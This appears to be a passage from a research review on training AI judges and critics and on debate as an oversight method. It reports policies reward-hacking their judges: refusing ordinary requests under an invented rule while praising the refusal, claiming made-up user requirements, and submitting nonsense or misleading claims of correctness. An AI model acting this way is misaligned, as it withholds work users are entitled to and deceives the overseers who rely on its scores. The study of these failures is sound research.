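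The judges trained by reinforcement learning alone wrote their own reasoning and were rewarded for accurate scores, but were never shown the gold-standard judge's reasoning. The larger of these judges agreed with the gold-standard judge as often as the 4-billion-parameter judge trained to imitate that reasoning. Policies trained against the larger judge still learned to exploit it, so writing some reasoning before the score was not enough to prevent exploitation.

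Giving a score-only judge rubrics did not make up for its lack of reasoning. The gold-standard judge wrote a rubric for each request, and the largest score-only judge used these rubrics both in its training and when it graded the policies. Its agreement rose to 89.7, higher than that of either reasoning judge, but the policies trained with it still hacked the reward. A rubric lists what to look for, while the copied reasoning also shows how the gold-standard judge applies its criteria to a particular response.

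Policies also generally earned higher gold-standard scores when their judges reasoned at greater length. The researchers had the gold-standard judge reason at low, medium and high effort and trained an 8-billion-parameter judge on each kind of reasoning. These judges wrote 43, 200 and 982 tokens of reasoning on average. Copying the gold-standard judge was necessary too, since the original Qwen3-4B, used as a reasoning judge without fine-tuning, produced only limited improvement.

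A plausible explanation is that a thousand tokens of reasoning contain much more information than a single score about how the gold-standard judge would treat other responses. A judge that copies the reasoning would then behave more like the gold-standard judge on the strange responses that appear late in policy training than one that copies only scores. A test made of ordinary responses cannot measure this difference.

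Judges that compare two responses showed the same split between versions with and without reasoning. At 8 billion parameters, the reasoning version agreed with the gold-standard judge on 94.8% of pairs, and the version without reasoning agreed on 90.0%. Only the policy trained with the reasoning version scored well with the gold-standard judge.

### High scores for bad responses

Liu and colleagues inspected 100 examples of responses from the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The policy consistently refused ordinary requests, invented a rule that forbade them, and added text that praised the refusal. It had not become more helpful, but the gold-standard judge gave such responses high scores, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against this pattern.

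The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares a model's responses with those of a baseline model. The policy scored 89.6% in creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and close to OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%, but only 39.1% on difficult technical requests. A second Llama policy, trained with the judge that compares pairs, scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on the technical requests. One of its methods was to claim that the user had set extra requirements that its own response met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as genuine. The policies trained from the two Qwen models did worse on the benchmark, so not every training run produces a trick that works on other judges.

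Policies exploited both kinds of judge, so the high gold-standard scores in the table do not show that the reasoning judges resisted exploitation. A score-only judge overrates many responses that its teacher would mark down, so the teacher's scores reveal the exploitation. A judge that copies the teacher's reasoning makes fewer errors of its own, and its remaining errors are mostly ones the teacher also makes. Training then leads the policy to exploit an error that the judge and its teacher share, which the teacher's scores cannot reveal.

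A judge trained by imitation thus inherits its teacher's blind spots, and closer imitation makes them harder to notice. A developer who compares the two during training may see near-perfect agreement and rising scores while the policy gets worse. Detecting this requires a check that does not share the teacher's errors, such as the manual inspection in this study.

### From the judge to the model it trains

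Liu and colleagues suggest several remedies, including using multiple judges together, which helps only if the judges have different blind spots. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, found that judges often share blind spots, and that a model can adopt its judge's blind spots as well as exploit them. Their judges were existing models with no imitation training, so the study shows blind spots passing from a judge to the model trained against it.

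Researchers trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" earned 0.5. A lenient judge gave the model no incentive to say "I don't know", so the researchers made the judges stricter. At the strictest setting, a judge accepted only 35% of the answers the model gave before this training.

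The 750 training questions included twelve about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly. The strict Qwen3.5-9B judge rejected eleven of those answers. After training, Llama refused to answer 98% of the former-state capital questions outside the training set that it had previously answered correctly. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused, so training had not erased the answers.

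To find the cause, Yue and Vance took a more lenient version of the judge's verdicts and changed only the twelve on former-state capitals. On new questions, the trained model rejected 5% of such capitals when all twelve answers had been accepted in training, and 90% when all twelve had been rejected. The model also rejected most of the answers in this category that the strict judge would have accepted.

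The judge's knowledge of individual answers hardly transferred to the model. Even training with a grader that had the right answers corrected only about one in a hundred of the model's answers to new questions. A reward can only favour answers the model already gives, and the model has to answer new questions without the grader. A pattern in the grader's rejections is easier to learn, because the model can recognise the same kind of question later.

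Using several judges did not solve the problem. When one of four judges from different developers rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76–88% of cases. When Yue and Vance trained two models using a majority vote of five judges, the models still lost 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals they could name before. Overall accuracy and the share of refusals did not reveal the loss, so a developer would have to break the refusals down by type of question to find it. The experiments cover only short factual answers, and the pattern may not hold for essays or long proofs.

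### Does fine-tuning make a judge easier to fool?

Judging is easier in mathematics, where a judge often has a reference answer, but Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found that policies could hack a fine-tuned judge there too. In their experiments, a program first compared the policy's answer with the reference answer by fixed rules. The program often rejected correct answers in unusual formats, so a model then rechecked the rejected answers.

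One study fine-tuned a small reasoning model on judgements filtered for correctness. On a fixed test, the share of correct answers that the model recognised rose from 49% to 62%, and the share of its acceptances that were right rose from 68% to 73%. When it was used as the judge to train a policy, however, the reward it gave jumped after about 450 steps, while the reward according to GPT-4o eventually fell steeply. The policy had learned to submit a single symbol or long stretches of nonsense. A policy trained with the same judge before fine-tuning did not collapse in this way, and it averaged 57.3 on mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.6 for the policy trained with the fine-tuned judge.

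The original judge had weaknesses too. Huang and colleagues tested the judges with 13 kinds of worthless answer. The fine-tuned judge accepted 35.0% of answers that opened with a misleading claim of correctness, and the original accepted 21.7%. The original also accepted 23.6% of nearly empty answers. The researchers suspect that their policy was too weak to find this weakness.

Fine-tuning does not always make a judge fragile. Huang and colleagues also tested xVerify-3B, a judge fine-tuned to give its verdict without any reasoning. None of the six representative attacks fooled it more than 1.1% of the time. In policy training, the average reward it gave stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. This seems to contradict Liu and colleagues, whose judges without reasoning failed, but the difference is probably due to the tasks. Judging a whole response without a reference takes much more thought than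 matching a short answer to one, so leaving out the reasoning does more harm. In matching, written reasoning also gives a misleading answer more chance to influence the verdict.

Two studies of judges without fine-tuning help show how well a judge's accuracy on a fixed test predicts whether it will hold up when a policy is trained against it. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small policies on school mathematics with judges that saw no reference answer. Across 12 combinations of policy and judge, no policy's average accuracy on new problems rose by more than 4 percentage points, but the judges' acceptance rates rose wherever Wang recorded them. In one case, acceptance rose from 57% to 91% while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. Judges that were initially better at separating right from wrong solutions were generally fooled less (rank correlation −0.69). *Reward Hacking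 in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with a panel of reference judges 76–82% of the time, with gpt-oss-120b, which agreed 92% of the time. The stronger judge reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it.

A fixed test thus seems more informative about judges that have not been fine-tuned for it. Their scores probably reflect general ability, which also helps with unusual responses. Fine-tuning on examples from the same source as the test can raise the score without an equal improvement elsewhere. This explanation is tentative because the studies differ in their tasks and models.

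### Newer models and unseen questions

A judge can also lose accuracy when nobody is trying to fool it. Singh and colleagues trained three judges on mathematics responses from older models, which solved 17–26% of the problems, and tested them on responses from newer models, which solved 42–50%. Each test pair contained a right and a wrong solution from the same model, so a judge could not succeed by preferring one model's style.

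They compared plain imitation of GPT-4o's correct judgements, direct preference optimisation (DPO), and the two combined. DPO gives the judge a correct and an incorrect judgement of the same pair and trains it to make the correct one relatively more likely. The figures below show the consistent accuracy of the largest judge, Mistral-24B, on unseen questions. Guessing scores 25% on this measure.

| Training method | Older models' responses | Newer models' responses | Newer models' responses, after retraining on such responses |
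|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8% | 38.0% | – |
| Imitation | 47.5% | 46.6% | 47.7% |
| DPO | 68.6% | 65.4% | 69.7% |
| Imitation and DPO | 71.4% | 65.2% | 71.1% |

Every trained judge was less accurate on the newer models' responses, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Singh and colleagues conclude that such judges generalise poorly to newer models. But untrained versions of the same judges also lost 2.7 to 4.7 points. The average loss was about 3.5 points in both cases, which suggests that the newer responses were simply harder to judge.

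Retraining better measures how much outdated examples reduce accuracy, because it compares two judges on the same responses. With plain imitation, a judge trained on newer responses beat one trained on older responses by only 0.3 to 2.0 points. With DPO, alone or combined with imitation, the gap was 4.0 to 7.6 points. Plain imitation therefore carried over best to newer models, but mainly because the judges had learned less from it. In the table, even the DPO judge trained on older responses was far more accurate than the imitation judge trained on newer ones. Retrained judges also remained useful on older responses, where their accuracy ranged from 3.3 points below to 2.1 points above that of judges trained on older responses.

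Continuing to train the old judge on new responses takes less compute than retraining from scratch, but Singh and colleagues found that it helped the three DPO judges less. It improved their accuracy on newer models' responses by 3.3, 0.0 and 0.7 points, while retraining from scratch improved it by 7.0, 4.3 and 4.4. Singh and colleagues still describe continued training as a balanced compromise.

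The loss on unseen questions is more clearly a result of training. The researchers compared the judges' accuracy on new responses to training questions with their accuracy on responses to unseen questions. Without training, the two were nearly the same. After plain imitation, accuracy was up to 4.7 points lower on unseen questions, though one judge did slightly better on them. After DPO, alone or combined with imitation, it was 2.8 to 10.2 points lower. The judges had probably learned some of the answers to the training questions, which helps them judge new responses to those questions but not to others. A developer who tests a judge on familiar questions will therefore overestimate its ability to find errors.

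These losses vary by subject. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 14 fields fell by at most 1.8 points for newer models' responses and 4.5 points for unseen questions. Drops were much larger elsewhere. For example, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic checking, cites a judge without reference answers that rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong responses but only 17% of a stronger model's.

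Performance falls most when a judge has learned an accidental feature of its examples, as the judges that Xu and Gao fine-tuned on agent logs did. Moving that feature lowered the performance of the 1.5-billion-parameter judge by 98 to 99 percentage points and that of the 8-billion-parameter judge by 31 to 36. Before fine-tuning, the same change lowered the larger model's performance by only 4.5 points.

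## Rewarding a judge for correct verdicts

A judge that copies a teacher's reasoning also picks up the teacher's mistakes, and someone has to supply that reasoning. A third method, reinforcement learning on known labels, needs neither a teacher nor an opponent. The judge writes its own reasoning and earns a reward for a correct verdict. Hong and colleagues describe this as the dominant way to train AI judges.

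### One update, step by step

The reward for a judgement with verdict v, on an item whose known label is v*, is

$$R=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } v=v^{*}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The usual training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several judgements of the same item and compares their rewards. The faulty solution of x² = 5x from the earlier example, which misses x = 0, has the label "incorrect". Suppose the judge writes five judgements of it:

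| Judgement | Verdict | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Dividing by x loses the solution x = 0 | Incorrect | 1 | +1.22 |
| 2. The check in step 2 contains an arithmetic mistake | Incorrect | 1 | +1.22 |
| 3. Both steps are valid | Correct | 0 | −0.82 |
| 4. The check confirms the answer | Correct | 0 | −0.82 |
| 5. The method is standard | Correct | 0 | −0.82 |

A judgement's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Here the average is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.49. The algorithm then makes every token of judgements 1 and 2 more likely and every token of the other three less likely, in proportion to each judgement's advantage. It limits the size of each change, and the updated judge writes the next group. The judge therefore always learns from text that it would currently write, unlike a judge trained to imitate a teacher.

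In the example, judgement 2 invents a mistake but gets the same reward as judgement 1, which finds the real one. And if all five verdicts had been the same, every advantage would have been zero and the judge would have learned nothing from the item. Errors that the judge never catches are therefore as hard to learn from here as in self-training. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that when a model was trained to solve problems, 35–49% of the groups with pass-or-fail rewards were useless because every reward in the group was the same.

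### J1

Meta published the best-known judge of this kind in May 2025. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on 22,000 pairs of responses in which the better one was known. About 5,000 pairs came from mathematics problems, where the worse response reached the wrong final answer. The other 17,000 came from ordinary user requests, with worse responses made the same way as for the self-taught evaluators described earlier.

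Before training, the smaller Llama model strongly favoured one position. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, it was right on 67.4% of the pairs in one order and 42.3% in the other. Whitehouse and colleagues trained on both orders of every pair. They also tried a consistency reward, which is 1 only if the judge picks the better response in both orders. On the PPE Correctness benchmark, this raised the share of pairs that the smaller judge got right in both orders from 39.1% to 43.9%, and reduced the share on which its verdict flipped from 36.8% to 28.7%. A version that scored each response separately got 53.8% of the pairs right, although it gave both responses the same score in 9.4% of pairs.

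The scores below are from the July 2025 version of the paper and are for J1 without the consistency reward. PPE Preference measures agreement with human preferences, PPE Correctness uses tasks with checkable answers, and RM-Bench tests whether a judge notices small errors and ignores style. The JudgeBench column counts only pairs that the judge got right in both orders.

| Judge | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
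|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, untrained as a judge | 56.4 | 54.7 | 54.0 | 32.3 |
| Llama 8B, imitation of DeepSeek-R1 | 59.4 | 58.4 | 69.3 | 30.5 |
| EvalPlanner 8B | 55.5 | 53.0 | 68.1 | 30.2 |
| J1 8B | 60.3 | 59.2 | 73.4 | 42.0 |
| Llama 70B, untrained as a judge | 65.9 | 65.7 | 69.5 | 48.6 |
| Llama 70B, imitation of DeepSeek-R1 | 66.1 | 71.1 | 80.8 | 46.0 |
| EvalPlanner 70B | 65.6 | 70.2 | 82.1 | 56.6 |
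| J1 70B | 66.3 | 72.9 | 82.7 | 60.0 |

EvalPlanner is the fairest comparison with J1 because it learned from the same pairs, through two rounds of direct preference optimisation (DPO). J1 scored 5 to 12 points higher than EvalPlanner at the smaller model size, but only 1 to 3 points higher at the larger. On another benchmark, RewardBench, the larger EvalPlanner scored 93.8 and the larger J1 scored 93.3.

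The comparison with imitation is less direct, because the imitation models in the table were trained to imitate 800,000 pieces of general reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, rather than exemplary judgements. Their low JudgeBench scores show that a model can learn to reason at length without becoming a consistent judge, but not how J1 would compare with a model trained to imitate the same amount of good judging.

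### CompassJudger-2

Imitation and a reward for the verdict can also go into the same training run. For *CompassJudger-2* (July 2025), Zhang, Cao and colleagues had a 72-billion-parameter model write eight judgements of each item, each covering what the user wanted, the strengths and weaknesses of both responses, and a verdict. They kept the judgements with the right verdict. The new judge imitated the reasoning in the ordinary way, but at the verdict it had a different loss:

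$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{verdict}}=\max\big(0,\;\gamma-\log p(\text{right verdict})+\log p(\text{wrong verdict})\big)$$

With γ set to 10, as in the experiments, this loss reaches zero only when the right verdict is about 22,000 times as probable as the wrong one. It gives the verdict much more weight than plain imitation does.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues derive the loss from the mathematics of reinforcement learning. But the judgements come from the larger model, so the judge never gets feedback on reasoning it generated itself. The method is closer to distillation with heavy weight on the verdict than to J1.

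The special loss raised the 7-billion-parameter judge's average on four benchmarks from 69.9 to 72.1, compared with 71.9 for a general model with 235 billion parameters. About two-thirds of the gain came from a single benchmark, and two other ways of weighting the verdict left the average almost unchanged. Most of the judge's ability therefore came from the filtered examples.

### Scores since 2025

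Newer judges outperform both. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (February 2026), Wang, Liu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter judge with verdict rewards as a baseline for their own method. In *JudgePanel* (August 2026), Qian, Zhang and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter judge to write out a discussion among several imagined evaluators before its verdict. The judge first learned to imitate real discussions between models and was then trained with reinforcement learning. This is not debate, because the evaluators try to agree and earn nothing for winning.

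| Judge | Date of score | Training | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| J1 8B | July 2025 | Verdict reward | 73.4 |
| J1 70B | July 2025 | Verdict reward | 82.7 |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues' baseline, 30B | February 2026 | Verdict reward | 84.9 |
| CompassJudger-2 7B | August 2026, in Qian and colleagues' tests | Imitation with weighted verdict | 75.3 |
| JudgePanel 14B | August 2026 | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 87.5 |
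| Hong and colleagues' baseline, 4B | September 2026 | Verdict reward | 81.9 |
| Hong and colleagues' baseline, 30B | September 2026 | Verdict reward | 85.8 |

The judge in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (October 2026) has the highest score among these reports, 90.8. It scored 88.3 on JudgeBench, but only 83.7 when its output was limited to 4,096 tokens, because it sometimes reached the limit before giving a verdict.

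Small score differences between papers mean little, because the same model can score differently in each. DeepSeek-R1 scored 88.6 on RM-Bench in Whitehouse and colleagues' tests and 86.0 in Hong and colleagues'. Small judges have clearly improved, however. By September 2026, a 4-billion-parameter judge trained with an ordinary verdict reward nearly matched the 70-billion-parameter J1 model. Better starting models probably explain much of this improvement, since the reward had not changed.

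### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

The invented arithmetic mistake in the worked example has a real counterpart. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a judge to score mathematical proofs 0, 0.5 or 1, and rewarded it according to how close its score was to an expert's. They found that the judge could earn the full reward on a flawed proof while describing problems that did not exist. They therefore trained a second judge, using experts' ratings of the first judge's analyses, to check whether the reported problems were real and justified the score. They multiplied the first judge's original reward by the second judge's rating. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of accuracy in the scores. However, the second judge also supplied these quality ratings, and the first judge had been trained to get high ratings from it.

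Wang, Liu and colleagues measured the problem in comparisons of everyday responses. They broke human explanations into separate reasons and counted how many of them a judge also gave. Training on verdicts alone reduced this share from 25% to 21%, and from 24% to 17% on creative writing. The proportion of the judge's stated reasons that praised the winner without comparing it with the loser rose from 18% to 62%. The judge could skip the work of checking the evidence and still earn the same reward.

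The judge's JudgeBench score rose from 75.7 to 82.0, and its RM-Bench score from 84.9 to 87.1, when it was rewarded only for correct verdicts backed by the reasons people had given. A policy trained with this judge also did better in creative writing, at 69.1% against 62.0%. Rewarding the reasons alone failed because the judge then gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning. The verdict reward is therefore necessary. Human explanations add information that it lacks, but they cost more to collect.

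### Helpful critics and discriminating critics

A critic can also be rewarded when its critique leads the author to a better revision. This trains the critic to write helpful comments, which is a different ability from telling whether the work was right to begin with. For example, "Check whether you have lost a solution" is useful advice on the x² = 5x solution, but a critic could give the same advice on every equation without detecting any errors.

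Xi, Huang and colleagues studied this in *Critique-RL* (ICLR 2026), using mathematics problems and an author model whose parameters stayed fixed. They first rewarded the critic either when the revised answer was correct or according to how much it improved on the original. This made the critic too cautious, so it rarely spoiled right answers but corrected few wrong ones. When they gave the largest reward for turning a wrong answer into a right one, the critic corrected more errors but also spoiled more right answers. In every case, the critic got better at recognising either right answers or wrong ones and worse at recognising the other.

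The critic's reward depends on the author's ability as well as the critic's own judgement. The critic earns nothing for detecting a real error that the author cannot fix, but it can still earn the full reward after objecting to a correct answer if the author ignores the objection.

To address this, Xi and colleagues train the two abilities in order. In the first stage, the critic receives a reward of 1 if it correctly says whether the original answer is right. In the second, it receives 1 for a correct revision plus 0.2 for a correct verdict, with a penalty for drifting from the first-stage critic. The table gives the results for a 3-billion-parameter author and critic on MATH, a set of competition problems. Retroformer and CTRL are earlier methods that reward only the outcome of the revision.

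| Critic's training | Author's accuracy after revision | Accuracy of critic's verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | 36.9% | – |
| Imitation | 44.2% | 66.5% |
| Retroformer | 44.5% | 65.1% |
| CTRL | 46.1% | 69.3% |
| Critique-RL, first stage only | 45.9% | 78.7% |
| Critique-RL, both stages | 48.6% | 82.8% |

Rewarding revisions alone thus hardly changed the critic's ability to detect errors, while rewarding verdicts improved it by about 12 points over imitation. The author improved less than the critic. Its accuracy would have been 53.3% if the critic had been told which answers were wrong, so the critic's remaining mistakes lowered the author's accuracy by nearly five points.

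The improvement carried over only partly to harder material. In one test, a 7-billion-parameter critic judged answers from a 72-billion-parameter model on TheoremQA, a set of university-level problems that the critic had not been trained on. The larger model was right 21.4% of the time, so a critic that approved every answer would have been too. Three other critics scored between 21.1% and 23.0%, which suggests that they approved nearly everything. The critic trained with Critique-RL did much better, at 46.6%, but rejecting every answer would have scored 78.6%.

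### Are labels scarcer than opponents?

J1 was trained with rewards for correct verdicts, without an opponent or any reasoning to copy. The critic in Critique-RL was trained the same way in its first stage, after imitation had given it a starting point. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind also trained a critic on ground-truth labels. Labelled errors can therefore teach a model to detect errors without debate. If a judge misses errors, its developer may need labels more than opponents.

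However, nearly all of this evidence comes from fixed tests. In the experiments at Meta and Yale, policies learned to exploit judges trained only by reinforcement learning.

The method also depends on labels that someone can check. These are easy to get in programming. *JURIST* (2026) describes a judge of computer code whose labels come from running each candidate program on test cases, with no human annotation. For ordinary requests, J1's developers had to create the worse response deliberately. Training raised the larger model's score by 7.2 points on PPE Correctness but by only 0.4 on PPE Preference, where the labels are real human choices. The verdict-trained judge was similarly weak when Hong and colleagues used their judges to pick the best of eight pieces of creative writing. Its choices beat a reference response 55.6% of the time, compared with 63.2% for the judge that had learned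 from human explanations.

Mathematical proofs fall in between, because experts can label them, but only slowly. Shao and colleagues began with expert scores and later automated the labelling. Their judge analysed each new proof many times, and further checks tested every problem it reported. If the checks confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If they confirmed no problems, it counted as correct. The automated labels replaced human ones in the last two rounds of training and agreed well with experts in spot checks. But if the judge misses an error in every attempt, the proof enters the training data as correct, and training then rewards the next version of the judge for accepting it.

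## Why debate should expose errors, and what it assumes

Supporters of debate hope that an opponent will expose errors that a judge would miss alone. The case for this is mostly theoretical and depends on conditions that real models may not meet.

### The rules of the game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the game in its simplest form. Two agents see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements until they reach a limit, and then a judge who has read everything decides who won. Each agent tries to maximise its own chance of winning. The game is zero-sum because one agent's win is the other's loss.

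Their example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would side with Bob. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one agent sees no way to change the judge's mind and resigns. Neither agent lists the merits of every destination. Each makes only its strongest reply. An agent that abandons its position loses, so if Alice had answered "Bali" by switching from Alaska to Hawaii, Bob should have won.

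The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can settle whether this is true in a given setting. If it is, they hope training will lead to an equilibrium in which both agents tell the truth as convincingly as they can. In an equilibrium, neither agent can do better by changing its strategy alone.

The judge in this proposal is a person, but people are too slow to judge every training debate. Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict human verdicts and having it judge most of the debates. So even the original version of debate relies on an AI judge that learns from examples. Irving and colleagues expect this judge to need less ability and less data than the debaters because they assume that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one.

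### Narrowing a long calculation to one line

An invented example shows how an opponent can save the judge work. The task is to start with 17 and take 16 steps, each time multiplying by 3 and keeping the last two digits. The correct result is 57, but the author makes a mistake in step 11 and reports 27. The judge has time to check only one multiplication.

The critic says the result is wrong. The author must state the value halfway through, and the critic must say which half contains the error. They repeat this with the disputed half until one step remains.

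| Round | Calculation in dispute | Author's value at the midpoint | Critic's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Steps 1–16, from 17 to 27 | 37 after step 8 | Steps 9–16 |
| 2 | Steps 9–16, from 37 to 27 | 67 after step 12 | Steps 9–12 |
| 3 | Steps 9–12, from 37 to 67 | 33 after step 10 | Steps 11–12 |
| 4 | Steps 11–12, from 33 to 67 | 89 after step 11 | Step 11 |

The judge multiplies 33 by 3, gets 99 instead of 89, and decides for the critic.

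The author can't hide the error by giving a different midpoint value. Suppose that in round 2 it gives the true value after step 12, which is 97. The critic then disputes steps 13–16, because they don't turn 97 into 27 as the author claims. If the author's claim about the whole calculation is false, its claim about at least one half must also be false, whatever midpoint value it gives. An author with the right result can give the true midpoint value every time, so the last step will be correct whichever half the critic disputes.

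Each round halves the disputed part, so a calculation with a million steps needs only 20 rounds. Irving and colleagues apply the same method to simulations, such as a model of a physical process, provided the simulation is deterministic. More generally, they argue that long arguments are usually long because they have many branches, and that a debate follows only one.

### Why more rounds let a weak judge settle harder questions

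Irving and colleagues make the idea precise with complexity theory, which classifies questions by how much time or memory a computer needs to answer them. They replace the human judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. This is the usual definition of a feasible computation. H reads a question q and any statements about it, and outputs 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no".

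| What the judge reads | When the answer is "yes" | Class of questions | Comparable training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question | H(q) = 1 | P | Supervised learning |
| The question and a certificate x | H(q, x) = 1 for some x | NP | Reinforcement learning |
| The question, a proposal x and a rebuttal y | There is an x for which H(q, x, y) = 1 whatever y is | Σ₂P | Two-round games |
| The question and many alternating statements | "There is an x₀ such that for every x₁ there is an x₂ …" | PSPACE | Games with a variable number of rounds |

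In the first row, the judge works alone. In the second, one agent gives it a certificate, which is evidence that the judge can check quickly. For instance, finding a delivery route that visits 200 addresses in under 300 kilometres may be very hard, but if an agent shows the judge such a route, the judge only has to add up the distances. An agent can't prove in the same way that no such route exists, because a list of longer routes doesn't rule out a short one.

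A single rebuttal helps a judge assess a claim about every alternative. A judge who can compare two holiday destinations can't compare Alaska with every place on Earth. But when Alice proposes Alaska, her opponent Bob will name a better place if there is one, so the judge only has to compare those two. Alice can be sure of winning only if her proposal survives every possible objection, so the one objection Bob chooses tests the condition "for every y".

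Further rounds allow objections to objections. If the number of rounds can grow as a power of the question's length, debate can answer every question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. The proof uses an established theorem that every PSPACE question can be written as a chain of alternating "there is" and "for every" conditions, followed by a quick check. Alice's statements fill in the "there is" conditions and Bob's fill in the "for every" conditions. If both play perfectly, Alice wins exactly when the answer is "yes".

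Counting prime numbers shows how large the gap between judge and debaters can be. There are about 10³⁰ whole numbers below 2¹⁰⁰, and the judge can't test them all. Alice states how many of them are prime and how many primes lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, so is her count for one of the halves. Bob points to that half, and they repeat the process on it. After 100 rounds, a single number remains. The judge only has to add and subtract, then test whether that number is prime.

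Imitation belongs in the first row of the table. Irving and colleagues argue that supervised learning, given enough data, can reproduce any judgement the supervisor can make, but can improve on the supervisor only by averaging out unsystematic errors. They call the comparison with complexity classes an analogy and don't expect real models to solve every PSPACE problem. Researchers believe, but haven't proved, that these classes differ.

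### What the argument assumes

The theorem assumes optimal play, which in the prime-counting example requires enormous computing power because Bob can point to the wrong half only if he knows the true counts. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras, deals with debaters whose computing time is limited. For questions that have a suitable debate protocol, the debater on the correct side can expect the larger reward even if it uses only strategies that run within a set time limit. The result proves that a good strategy exists, but training still has to find it.

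Current models are some way from optimal play. Irving told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in a 2026 interview that models lose accuracy after a couple of turns of adversarial argument, whereas people can debate for hours and exchange hundreds of points. The halving argument needs 20 reliable turns for a calculation of a million steps, so models that are reliable for only a few turns would limit it to very short calculations.

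The opponent must also be strong enough. Irving draws an analogy to training in the board game Go, where a model that trains against an opponent of fixed strength learns tricks that beat that opponent, then loses badly to a better one. He noticed the same problem in his own play as a strong amateur after too many games against beginners. An author facing a weak critic could likewise learn to make errors the critic overlooks. Self-play reduces this risk because the critic improves with the author.

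The judge in the theorem is limited only in computing power. It applies its rule without bias, ignores eloquence and never gets the final check wrong. If a judge could be persuaded that 3 × 33 is 89, the rest of the debate would be worthless. The AI judges in the Meta and Yale experiments were very different from the theorem's judge, since policies won high scores from them with refusals and invented rules.

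The judge must also be able to trust the evidence. Two agents can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody shows the judge the coin. Irving and colleagues let debaters reveal small parts of a source that is too long for the judge to read, such as a passage from a web page, but what they reveal must be genuine.

### Errors that neither side can find

Debate can fail even with an honest, capable critic and a fair judge. Beth Barnes discovered this in experiments where people debated the answers to physics problems before a judge who didn't know them. She found several ways for a dishonest debater to win and changed the rules to prevent them, but one remained. The dishonest debater gave a false argument with many parts, and neither debater could find the flaw. The honest one could say only that there was probably a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest one replied that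 a real mistake would be easy to point out. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes the problem more exactly. A debater splits a question into smaller questions and answers each one. Exactly one answer is wrong, but finding it would take more computation than either side can manage. The critic has to choose one answer to dispute and will almost certainly choose a correct one.

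In the standard illustration, from Barnes, x is the product of two secret primes with 300 digits each. Quick tests can show that x isn't prime without finding its factors. The author claims that x is prime and supports this with 1,000 smaller claims, each that x has no factor in a certain range. Together the ranges cover every possible value of the smaller factor, so exactly one claim is false. To identify it, the critic would have to locate the factor, which no known method can do in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer for a number this large. A critic who guesses at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the false claim.

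The 16-step calculation didn't have this problem because the critic could repeat the steps and see where the values diverged. For the prime number, the critic can get around the problem by showing the judge the quick test. With a long argument about physics, the critic may not be able to do either.

No simple change to the judge's instructions solves this. If the judge decides for the author whenever the critic can't name a flaw, obfuscation will be rewarded, but a judge who accepts "there must be a mistake somewhere" will reject every long argument, including the sound ones.

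### Asking for probabilities

Brown-Cohen, Irving and others designed prover-estimator debate as a reply. The author, now called the prover, again splits its claim into smaller ones. Its opponent, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true, and doesn't have to say which of them is false. The prover then chooses one for the next round, ideally the one the estimator is most wrong about, and the process repeats until the claims are simple enough to check directly.

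In the prime-number example, the estimator can give each of the 1,000 claims a 99.9% probability of being true, which correctly reflects that one is false and the estimator can't tell which. The prover would profit from choosing the false claim, but it can't tell which one that is either. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* formalises this with computational indistinguishability, which means that no feasible computation can tell two things apart. A prover that could tell the false claim from the true ones could exploit the estimator's ignorance, but an estimator of similar ability should be able to learn to tell them apart too.

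*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) summarises what the protocol promises. A prover that makes correct claims and splits them up properly has a positive expected reward, and one that makes incorrect claims has a negative expected reward if the estimator is well calibrated. Good calibration means, for example, that 90% of the claims the estimator rates 90% likely are true. The promise requires that the prover can break the claim into checkable parts in a reasonable number of rounds, and that the estimator responds to the prover as well as possible.

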